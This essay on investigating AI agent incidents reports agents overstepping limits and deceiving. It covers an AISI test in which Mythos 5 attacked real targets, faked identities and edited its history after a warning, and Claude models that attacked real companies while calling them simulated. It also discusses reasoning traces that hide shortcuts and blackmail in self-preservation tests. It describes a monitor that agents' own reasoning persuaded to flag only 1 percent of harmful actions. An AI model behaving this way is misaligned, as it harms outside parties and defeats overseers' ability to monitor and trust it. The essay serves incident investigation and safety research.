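AISI's test used much the same design for all 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, no cyber classifiers and nobody approving their steps, yet in 112 runs AISI found nothing outside the scope of the test. Recording a run only as "fully autonomous" would not distinguish the worst run from an uneventful one.

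To establish effective autonomy, the investigator can ask at each marked point whether a person had set the goal, chosen the method or approved the step, and whether anyone could have intervened in time. In the worst run, people had set the goal, but the agent chose the project, the method and the identities. Nobody approved those choices, and AISI had no system for monitoring the run as it happened.

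Other parties still limited what the agent could achieve. GitHub's registration checks blocked some of its attempts to create accounts, its hold on first-time contributors slowed the code review, and the maintainer made the final decision on the change. The agent had wide freedom in what it tried but much less control over what took effect. This difference is worth recording because those outside checks were the main reason harm was prevented.

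An agent can also have more autonomy in practice than on paper. If a coding agent needs approval for every command but its user approves everything without reading it, its effective autonomy may be close to that of AISI's agents.

### Tracing the delegation chain

In this case the delegation chain is fairly short:

1. Anthropic gave AISI, as a trusted testing partner, access to Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers.
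2. AISI's evaluators wrote the task and provided a virtual machine with internet access.
3. The agent received the task through the scaffolding and worked on it alone.
4. The agent created accounts and tried to enlist the maintainer, other people's AI coding tools and other agents.

For each link, the record should give the task, permissions and identity passed along it. AISI's permission covered the simulated networks and downloading tools. Nobody had delegated the authority to register accounts under invented names, so the chain of permission breaks between the third and fourth links. The chain alone does not determine who is legally responsible for what happened after the break.

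Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to track delegation so they can find where a breach began. Reused accounts complicate this, because an agent that picked up another agent's token got its task from AISI and its access from a different run. The record needs to trace the agent's task and its access separately.

Organisations can test before an incident whether they could establish what an agent did. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises them to pull their existing logs and see whether they can reconstruct the agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals, and whatever it left behind.

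### Sorting the causes

The three kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish cover most of what AISI and others have named.

| Kind of cause | Entry for the AISI incident |
|---|---|
| System | AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers |
| System | The system prompt urged persistence and set no limits on internet use |
| System | Compaction produced a summary that described real people as simulated |
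| Contextual | The agents had more internet access than the task required |
| Contextual | In some runs, the task prompt wrongly excluded the intended way in |
| Cognitive, understanding | The agent took an unrelated project for part of the task |
| Cognitive, decision-making | The agent chose deception over stopping, and continued after the warning |

In the easier range the agent started inside the target network, and in the harder one it first had to get in. Some runs on the harder range used the wrong prompt, which put the real entry point out of scope and left no legitimate solution. The system prompt advised the agent, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". It explained how to submit a flag but gave no way to report that the task seemed impossible. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions.

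Ezell and colleagues' appendix helps make the cognitive entries more specific. For the mistaken target, the closest item is drawing conclusions from insufficient information. The agent had searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a project that matched, so its own search produced the resemblance. The decision to deceive could fall under improper criteria for choosing between options or too little consideration of alternatives. An investigator would need the reasoning traces to decide which.

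Two of AISI's admissions have no obvious place in the table. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Shappell and Wiegmann's aviation scheme has levels for supervision and the organisation, but Ezell and colleagues' three categories have no equivalent. Someone using their framework should add a line for supervision, or the record will overemphasise the agent and its prompt.

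A list of causes also doesn't show which of them mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues partly tested one, the missing prohibition, by restarting the worst run in simulation from an edited version of its summary. With 16 edits, including a statement that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. When they added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25. An explicit prohibition would probably have helped a great deal, but it would not have been a reliable safeguard. The researchers put the prohibition in the summary, and one in the original prompt might work differently.

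They also suspect that training contributes, because rewarding models for finishing tasks may favour reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect, since they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model, so a record should list this explanation as a hypothesis.

### Whether the set-up explains it

Willison was most surprised that AISI had run these agents without network restrictions. Given that and the disabled classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. If the set-up fully explains the attacks, there is little point in recording the agents' choices.

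AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, but argues that the wrong prompts do not fully explain it, because in some runs agents acted this way despite having the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the prompts, but it does not answer Willison, because the runs with correct prompts had the same open internet access and disabled classifiers.

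The comparison between models is better evidence. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs and took an unsanctioned action in the other nine. The other five models had that access too, and none of them took an unsanctioned action in 44 runs. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those 44 runs would have included one, assuming a similar mix of tasks.

Järviniemi and colleagues later tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, and the other four in 1 percent or less. Some of this gap may come from models recognising the test. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5 did, and in 89 percent of samples GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its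 tool results were fabricated. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement in newer models is real. Still, differences this large under the same conditions are hard to explain by the set-up alone.

Willison's point is strongest as a criticism of AISI. If the behaviour was foreseeable, AISI should have restricted the network, and that belongs in the record's line on supervision. Foreseeability doesn't change the entry recording that, after a public warning, the agent edited its history and tried again.

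## What it means to write that an agent intended something

Once there is a timeline, readers of the record will want to know whether the agent meant to do what it did. A writer who uses words like "intended", "believed" and "decided" answers that question and also changes what readers expect to happen next. Suppose a coding agent deletes a table. If the cause was a wrong file path, a defender can expect the same failure wherever that path appears again. If the agent was hiding a mistake, blocking the delete command may not be enough, because the agent may find another way to hide it.

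In criminal law, the choice between words such as "intentionally" and "recklessly" can change the offence. Section 1030 of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (govinfo), the main US law on computer crime, contains three offences of damaging a computer. The first requires that the person caused the damage intentionally, the second that they caused it recklessly, and the third requires no particular attitude to the damage. All three require a deliberate first step, such as sending a command or getting in without authorisation. For a first offence that costs victims at least $5,000 and hurts nobody, the maximum prison terms are ten years, five years and one year respectively. The American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) reports a sentencing case in which the court held that an offence requiring only recklessness was not a violent felony under a federal statute.

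Prosecutors can't charge an agent. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) points out that current law does not recognise AI systems as persons, so liability has to attach to people. But a record about an agent may become evidence about its operator or developer, and a loosely chosen verb could then mislead a court.

### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, you trace the machine's electrical state. From the design stance, you follow its program and assume nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, you assume the computer has certain information and goals, and work out the most reasonable move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for anyone to predict in practice except from the intentional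 stance.

Dennett treats the choice of stance as a practical matter. Someone playing against a computer does well to treat it as a rational player, while someone repairing it needs the physical stance. The opponent's predictions are the same whether they speak of the computer's beliefs or of "belief-analogues". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by treating it as rational is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

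On Dennett's account, we assume by default that a system believes the relevant truths its experience has made available to it, and ascribing a false belief requires an explanation of how the system came to hold it. People are rightly sceptical of someone who watched a gun being loaded and then claims not to have known it was loaded. An investigator who writes that the agent in the AISI incident believed the maintainer was simulated should therefore show where that belief came from. One possible source is the summary that called real people "sims".

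The intentional stance also cannot predict a breakdown, because anyone who takes it assumes that the system works well. If an agent deleted the wrong folder because the scaffolding cut a file path short, looking for the agent's reasons would be a waste of time.

A more serious objection is that the stance fits almost anything. Dennett applies it to thermostats, and quotes an electrician who said that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different sensations. Describing these movements as a search for food shows what they have in common, which a purely mechanical description would be unlikely to do. A thermostat has a single mechanism, so mentioning its goal adds very little.

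Bennett's condition is quite good at picking out the cases in this field where "intended" adds information. In the worst AISI run, the agent changed its connection, created false identities and edited its history. These actions have little in common as commands, but together they make sense as attempts to get one code change accepted. The public accounts of the Replit deletion describe no such pattern, so "the agent intended to delete" would add nothing to "the agent deleted".

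### A definition based on what would have changed the action

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it, but they have not agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) quotes a well-known textbook that calls the attempt "the road to hell". One promising approach compares what the agent did with what it would have done if the outcome had been certain whatever it did.

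*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had their action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

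Their full definition compares whole policies and allows for chance. For a single choice it comes down to the following. Let a be the action the agent took, a′ an alternative, U the value the agent places on the result, and O a set of outcomes. The agent intended the outcomes in O if

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O fixed as it would be under a]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the same condition. The left side is the value the agent expects from what it did. The right side is the value it would expect from the alternative if something else had secured the same outcomes.

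Suppose an agent's disk is full, and the largest file is a log that records an error the agent made. Deleting the file frees space and removes the record of the error, but the effort loses the agent 1 point. Leaving the file alone is worth 0 points.

| What the agent values | Delete the file | Leave it, with space freed another way | Leave it, with the record gone anyway | Leave it, with both secured | Intended outcome |
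|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space 10, hiding 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Freeing space |
| Space 0, hiding 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Hiding the error |
| Space 5, hiding 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Both |

In the first row, deleting the file is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If someone had enlarged the disk, leaving the file would be worth 10, so the agent would have had no reason to delete it. If someone had removed the record in another way, the agent would still have deleted the file. Losing the record was therefore a side effect, but the log would contain the same command if the agent had wanted to hide the error.

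In the last row, enlarging the disk does not stop the deletion, and neither does removing the record, because either aim alone is enough reason for the agent to delete the file. An investigator who tests one change at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had neither aim. The agent leaves the file alone only when both changes are made together.

### How the answer depends on the question

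If the investigator records only one outcome, "the file is gone", instead of separating the space from the record, then the agent intended that outcome in all three rows. "The agent intended to delete the file" may therefore be true without giving the agent's reason.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show the same effect with a runaway trolley. Someone diverts it onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. In a model where the collision and the man's death are separate events, the person intended the collision but not the death, whereas in a model where they are one event, the person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and that people may disagree about which model is right.

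What an agent intended also depends on the alternative its action is compared with. Suppose the agent in the first row could also have compressed the file, which frees the same space but takes 2 points of effort. Compared with leaving the file alone, the agent deleted it to free space. But its only reason to delete the file rather than compress it was to save 1 point of effort. A record should therefore name the alternative, for example "deleted the file instead of compressing it".

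Ward and colleagues correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of intending a particular result, which picks the best result that the agent considers possible. That result can depend on luck. A video recommender that earns points for viewing time would "intend" its user to fall asleep with the app running, even if it had no way to cause that. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence. If a scheduled clean-up happened to erase an agent's log, the agent did not intend this, however convenient it was.

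The definition also covers the means an agent uses to reach its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if it already had them. If AISI's agent created false identities to get its change accepted, it intended the maintainer to believe they were real. The time the maintainer lost was a side effect, which the agent did not intend.

What the agent intended still depends on what it believed. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him that way. If AISI's agent believed the maintainer was part of a simulation, it intended to deceive whoever controlled the project but did not intend to deceive a real person.

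### Applying the test to a language model

Nobody can look up the points that a real agent assigns to outcomes, so Ward and colleagues offer a version that requires only observing behaviour. The investigator guarantees the outcome by other means and checks whether the agent then acts differently. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, a 2026 paper, calls the approach "behavioral rather than mentalistic". The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the agent always does what is best for its goals and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

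Ward and colleagues tested the definition on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user had already said the word but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead, which fits the definition.

In another test, which went less well, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues consider two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make the explosive.

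The same could happen with the agent that deleted its log. If it is told that someone has enlarged the disk, it may infer that someone is watching the disk, and an agent with something to hide might behave better for that reason alone. Experiments on real logs have to allow for this.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers use finer categories than "intended" and "not intended". The *Model Penal Code*, an influential American model for criminal statutes, distinguishes four mental states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), US federal law has no uniform definitions of its own, but federal courts sometimes look to the code. The second column of the table gives the Research Service's examples, in which a glass falls from a rooftop restaurant. The last column applies the same distinctions to an agent.

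| Mental state | The person with the glass | Evidence needed from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Throws it at a fan of the other team, hoping to hit them | The harm was its aim or a means to it, so it would have acted differently had the harm been certain anyway |
| Knowledge | Drops it into a crowd, almost certain that it will hit someone | Before acting, it had worked out that the harm was practically certain |
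| Recklessness | Leaves it on the ledge, aware that it may fall on someone | Its text mentions a serious risk, and it went ahead without good reason |
| Negligence | Leaves it on the ledge without thinking of the risk | A warning was available, nothing suggests that the agent took it into account, and a careful agent would have done so |

Of the four, Ward and colleagues' definition is meant to capture only purpose. Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, so in law he destroyed it knowingly, even though he did not intend to. An investigator who writes that an agent "did not intend" to destroy the backups may mean only that this wasn't its aim, but a reader could easily think the agent had no idea it would happen.

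The code also treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe the opposite. The open question about AISI's agent is roughly whether it suspected that the maintainer was real or actually believed the maintainer was a simulation. Carrying on despite that suspicion looks like knowledge or recklessness, while acting on the belief looks like a mistake, and possibly a negligent one.

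Negligence depends on what the agent should have known, not only on what it believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. They judge the doctor by the probability of harm that the warnings would have conveyed, not by the doctor's own estimate. An investigator can judge an agent the same way when a tool's output contained a warning, but there is no accepted standard for what a careful agent would notice. It is often more useful to ask whether the people who set the agent up were negligent, because they could have read the same warnings and restricted its access.

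None of this makes an agent legally reckless or negligent. The code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and describes purpose as a "conscious object". No log can establish that an agent was conscious of anything. The four terms help sort the evidence, but how courts apply them when software acts is a separate matter.

### Whether to use these words at all

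Some researchers would rather not use words like "intend" for AI systems at all. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against saying that these systems believe, know or intend things. They also mention a definition of lying for language models that leaves out intent, because its creators thought the term had no clear meaning for such models.

The sceptics have a good case about incident records. The Replit agent's reply about panic may lead readers to imagine a frightened employee, whom they would naturally want to reassure or discipline. Neither response would have separated the test database from the live one. Such wording can also make it too easy for people to avoid blame. Chiappetta and Mahari worry that users and developers may both escape accountability, leaving the system as the apparent source of the action even though it cannot bear responsibility.

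Ward and colleagues argue, however, that careful substitutes for "intended" can be vaguer than the word itself. They quote a paper that describes a system as acting "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and object that it isn't clear what this means. Their own definition at least leads to a test that the agent can fail. Leaving out goals can also make a record less accurate. A list of the commands AISI's agent ran, without their purpose, would omit that the agent kept changing its methods, which is what a defender most needs to know.

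Ezell and colleagues take a middle course with their label "cognitive error". In their example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website may overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose an unsafe way to collect card details, or forget to handle errors. Each of these descriptions suggests where to look for a repair, and none requires a view about minds. The word "error" suits the assistant well but fits poorly when an agent edits its history after a public warning. A reader may conclude that better information would have prevented the edit, when the agent may have been pursuing its goal competently.

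Chiappetta and Mahari propose scoring the system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment (how well it keeps to a plan over time) and coherence, then averaging the scores. The average places the system at one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer oversight. Nobody has validated the scale yet, and the average can hide a low score on an important dimension. A system with no foresight and full marks on everything else would score 3.2, the second-highest level, even though foresight separates knowledge from negligence. The score also describes what a system tends to do, so it cannot establish what an agent was aiming at in a particular run.

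The sceptics rightly object to records that state an aim as though someone had observed it. Writers should address this by labelling the aim as an inference rather than leaving it out.

### Three grades of wording

A record can keep what the agent did, what it wrote as its reason and what the investigator infers in separate sentences. For the agent with the full disk, they might look like this:

| Grade | Example sentence |
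|---|---|
| What the agent did | "At 14:02 the agent deleted a 38 GB log file that recorded its failed database update." |
| What it wrote as its reason | "In its reasoning trace just before the command, it wrote that the disk was full and the file was safe to remove." |
| What the investigator infers | "The investigator infers, with moderate confidence, that the agent was freeing space, because it had searched for the largest files and left two smaller records of the same failure untouched." |

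The first sentence needs a verb that the log can support, such as "deleted", "sent" or "registered". Verbs like "ignored", "pretended" and "tried to" don't belong there because they imply a belief or an aim. "Ignored the freeze" implies that the agent had noticed the freeze, so "deleted the database during the freeze" is the better wording. The second sentence should make clear whether the agent wrote its reason before or after the action. "Intended", "believed" and "decided" belong only in the third sentence, with the evidence and the investigator's confidence.

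The public material on the Replit deletion is enough to write the first two sentences, but without the log, the third can only be "The agent's aim is unknown."

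## Testing an agent's stated beliefs against its log

An agent's log often contains sentences about its own situation, such as "this is a simulated network", but these may not reflect what the agent believes. In July 2026, Anthropic more or less copied such sentences into the record as beliefs. It withdrew the claim six weeks later, after testing the sentences against the rest of the log.

On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that its Claude models had attacked real organisations because they believed the organisations' systems were part of a simulation. The company judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, which put most of the blame on the set-up. On 9 September, it revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what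 it is doing, and recklessness, in the everyday rather than the legal sense of a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims based "solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Four incidents and seven runs

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, the kind of test that AISI ran. Irregular, an outside partner, built all of the exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. No prompt listed which systems were in scope. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

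The July account covered three incidents and six runs because it did not yet include the January incident, which involved Opus 4.6. In the wider search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

| Model | Runs | What it did | What it wrote about its target |
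|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The internet it had reached was simulated |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and downloaded and changed user records | The company was real but part of the exercise |
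| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down, broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | It was inside a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke its own target by accident, could not abort the task, and entered a third party's machine | The machine belonged to the exercise |

In July, Opus 4.7 looked worst because it was the only model that kept attacking after recognising that a system was real. The research model looked best because it stopped. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might be responding better. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5 and suspected that the research model had stopped partly by luck. It had tested the three incidents since July, though their logs were the same. It has not yet examined the Opus 4.6 run in the same depth.

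### Reading the reasoning trace

It makes sense to read the trace first, because it shows which explanations are worth testing and where in the run each one appeared. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that uploading to the real registry would be an attack and not acceptable, then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to the July account, its reasons were that it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections and that the year 2026 looked staged.

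Counting such passages guards against relying on a few striking quotations. Anthropic found that, in its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated its tool results as part of a simulation 72 percent of the time and did not address whether they were real 27 percent of the time. It clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent. In five places it wrote that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, but none of these passages came just before a harmful action.

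A sentence in the trace may have had little to do with the action that followed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models act as they do, describes tests in which models blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often models resorted to blackmail. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 percent. Someone who had only read the traces could easily have recorded self-preservation as the motive and missed the instruction.

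### How far a trace can be trusted

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

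If those signs track the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who read only the traces would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which points to the penalty as the cause.

When a model openly mentions breaking a rule in its trace, that is fairly good evidence that it had registered the rule. A trace that doesn't mention the rule is much weaker evidence that the model hadn't registered it, since about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned even at the start of this run. An investigator should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, because most operators have no other way to find out.

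Still, an agent can be far more candid in its trace than in what it tells its user. In a case described in *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, Google's Gemini 3 received an unexpected response from a tool. In its trace, the model identified the rule it had to follow and a safe way to refuse, but it broke the rule anyway and hid this from the user. A record based on the final message would have omitted the violation.

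The Mythos 5 trace raises a different problem. The model discussed the simulation openly and at length, but its conclusion was false and most of the evidence pointed the other way. Even a trace that matched the model's internal process perfectly could not show that the model had a good reason for its conclusion.

### Asking the agent at different points

Lemkin questioned the Replit agent after the event and got one answer. A better method is to give copies of the model the log up to a chosen action, add a question as if a person had interrupted, and collect many answers. The investigator then repeats this at other points in the log and compares the answers.

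Anthropic asked copies of Mythos 5 whether their actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to publishing the package, the copies accepted this possibility in up to about 88 percent of answers. The figure fell to around 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the agent published the package, near action 1,400. It rose to about 40 percent after the scaffolding compacted the log for the second time. Evidence that the internet was real had grown during the run, so the evidence can't explain the fall. The amount of the agent's own earlier reasoning in its input had also grown.

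Small changes in how Anthropic asked also affected the answers. Copies acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers under the normal wording, and in 27 percent when the question was framed as a private note that operators would not read. When a copy admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated in 56 percent of replies, and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. As Anthropic points out, at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of a belief.

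Opus 4.7 said 89 percent of the time that the company was real, and 75 percent of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. When asked who exactly had authorised it and whether this covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission. But the same question also covered what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant of permission, which practically supplied the answer. The concession therefore shows that the model could work out the problem when prompted, but not that it had done so before being asked.

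### Showing the evidence without its context

To test whether a model can read the evidence correctly, the investigator shows fresh copies of it one tool result at a time, without the rest of the log, and asks whether the result comes from a real or a simulated system. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model in the original run judged about 1 percent that way. For the research model, Anthropic looked only at the part of the run in which the model was actively debating whether the system was real. Fresh copies took 66 percent of that evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 31 percent for the model in the original run.

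The 79 and 1 percent are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the agent only sometimes raised it. The agent had also been told that it had no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One observation changes the odds only to 99 to 2. Seven independent observations multiply the odds of the real internet by 2⁷ = 128, which makes it the better explanation, at 128 to 99.

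A good simulation looks real throughout, however, so its details are not independent of each other. According to the July account, such exercises commonly include realistic details. It is therefore more telling that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. The research model did, and spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on the question, but still got the answer wrong. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, copies of the model concluded that they were in a simulation 75 percent of the time, so the mistake was not a fluke.

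### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

Unlike these methods, resampling can show whether the stated belief affected the action. The investigator restarts copies of the model from a point in the log, some with the log unchanged and some with the relevant evidence altered, and compares what they do. If an agent attacked because it thought the target was simulated, copies given better evidence that the target is real should stop more often.

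The table shows how often copies continued in Anthropic's main experiments. The rates can be compared within a model but not between models, because the starting points and replay lengths differ.

| Model | Change to the log | Copies that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
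| Opus 4.7, attacking the company | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model, recognising the company | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Company made to look fictitious | 100% |
| Research model | Neutral reasoning inserted | 86% |
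| Research model | Reasoning inserted that the target is real | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of Mythos 5 copies whose reasoning mentioned that possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, yet the copies went ahead about as often as before. This is the best evidence against the July account, because if the agent had been relying on a belief that the target wasn't real, those signs should have changed its behavior more. But stating outright that the target was real did stop the copies from using the original route, though 22 percent then looked for a simulated way to publish the package. An agent that did not care at all whether its target was real would have carried on. Mythos 5 may have held a genuine belief that took overwhelming evidence to shift, or it may have kept up a convenient claim for as long as the evidence allowed. These experiments can't show which, though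 Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

Opus 4.7's actions depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the systems were real, which fits what it wrote. Clear notices about who may access a system would therefore probably have helped a lot with Opus 4.7, but a defender facing an agent like Mythos 5 would do better to cut off the network.

The research model's results show why a single run is weak evidence of good behaviour. In the original log it recognised a real company and stopped, but only 5.5 percent of copies did so within ten actions. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the agent would need about 13 stretches to have a better than even chance of stopping, since 1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 0.52. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the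 truth.

Inserting neutral reasoning raised the stopping rate from 5.5 to 14 percent, although it added no evidence. Editing a log can change behaviour by itself, so it is fairer to compare inserted reasoning with the neutral version than with the untouched log. An added clue may also suggest to the agent that someone is watching, as in the example of the enlarged disk. The copies also inherit every harmful step before the restart, which may encourage them to continue.

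Anthropic measured part of that momentum by adding a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three turns since reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A record of an agent breaking an instruction should therefore include how long before the action the agent had last read that instruction.

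Resampling can test the task as well as the agent. Anthropic restarted copies of the research model at the point where the original target went down, and gave them a command to end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. Every copy gave up within four turns. The lack of a working exit belongs among the causes of the incident. The same is true of the Opus 4.6 run, in which the agent tried to abort, failed because of another misconfiguration, and tried to give up seven more times.

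### Examining the model's internal activations

A model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes each piece of text. Anthropic used two tools to look in these activations for doubts the model had not written down. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in a paragraph of text. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps".

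Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19 percent) had an autoencoder description indicating that it was real. The template lens detected words of uncertainty at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2 percent in comparison text. Both results suggest unwritten doubt, but neither is strong evidence, because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the lens scores only single words.

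Some descriptions of the model's follow-up answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing". The tool may only have been describing the text, since, as Anthropic notes, the model was writing an argument for continuing at that moment. Anthropic treats all this evidence as inconclusive by itself, and a record should describe it that way too. If a model's internals are not public, only the developer and people it gives access to can run this test.

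### Repeating the situation from the start

Investigators need fresh runs without the original agent's history to learn whether a model tends to behave this way, rather than why it did so once. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so 31 and 33 percent of the time.

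The AI system running the exercise was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary work. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. The situation was fake, so the exercise can't show how the same model would treat real people. The comparison between models is more useful, though Anthropic has reservations about exact rankings too.

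Part of the difference may come from training. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had worried that these exercises made the model lazy, but now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. An incident record can list the omission as a probable contributing cause, since Anthropic did not find a definitive one.

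### When the agent's reasoning persuades the reviewer

Few organisations can read millions of transcripts by hand, so models review them instead. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. With the agent's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

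Leaving out the reasoning is only a partial solution. The same monitor would probably have caught the research model only because that agent noticed and described the harm it had done. Reviewers should run the check both with and without the reasoning, and have a person look at any run where the results differ. The results for the Mythos 5 run would have differed greatly.

The same weakness could affect the investigation itself. Anthropic used language models to sort most of the answers and reasoning passages in its assessment, and could not check all of them by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions. A grader that is too lenient will be lenient in both conditions, which distorts the individual rates more than the difference between them.

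### The developer's interest and the missing outside review

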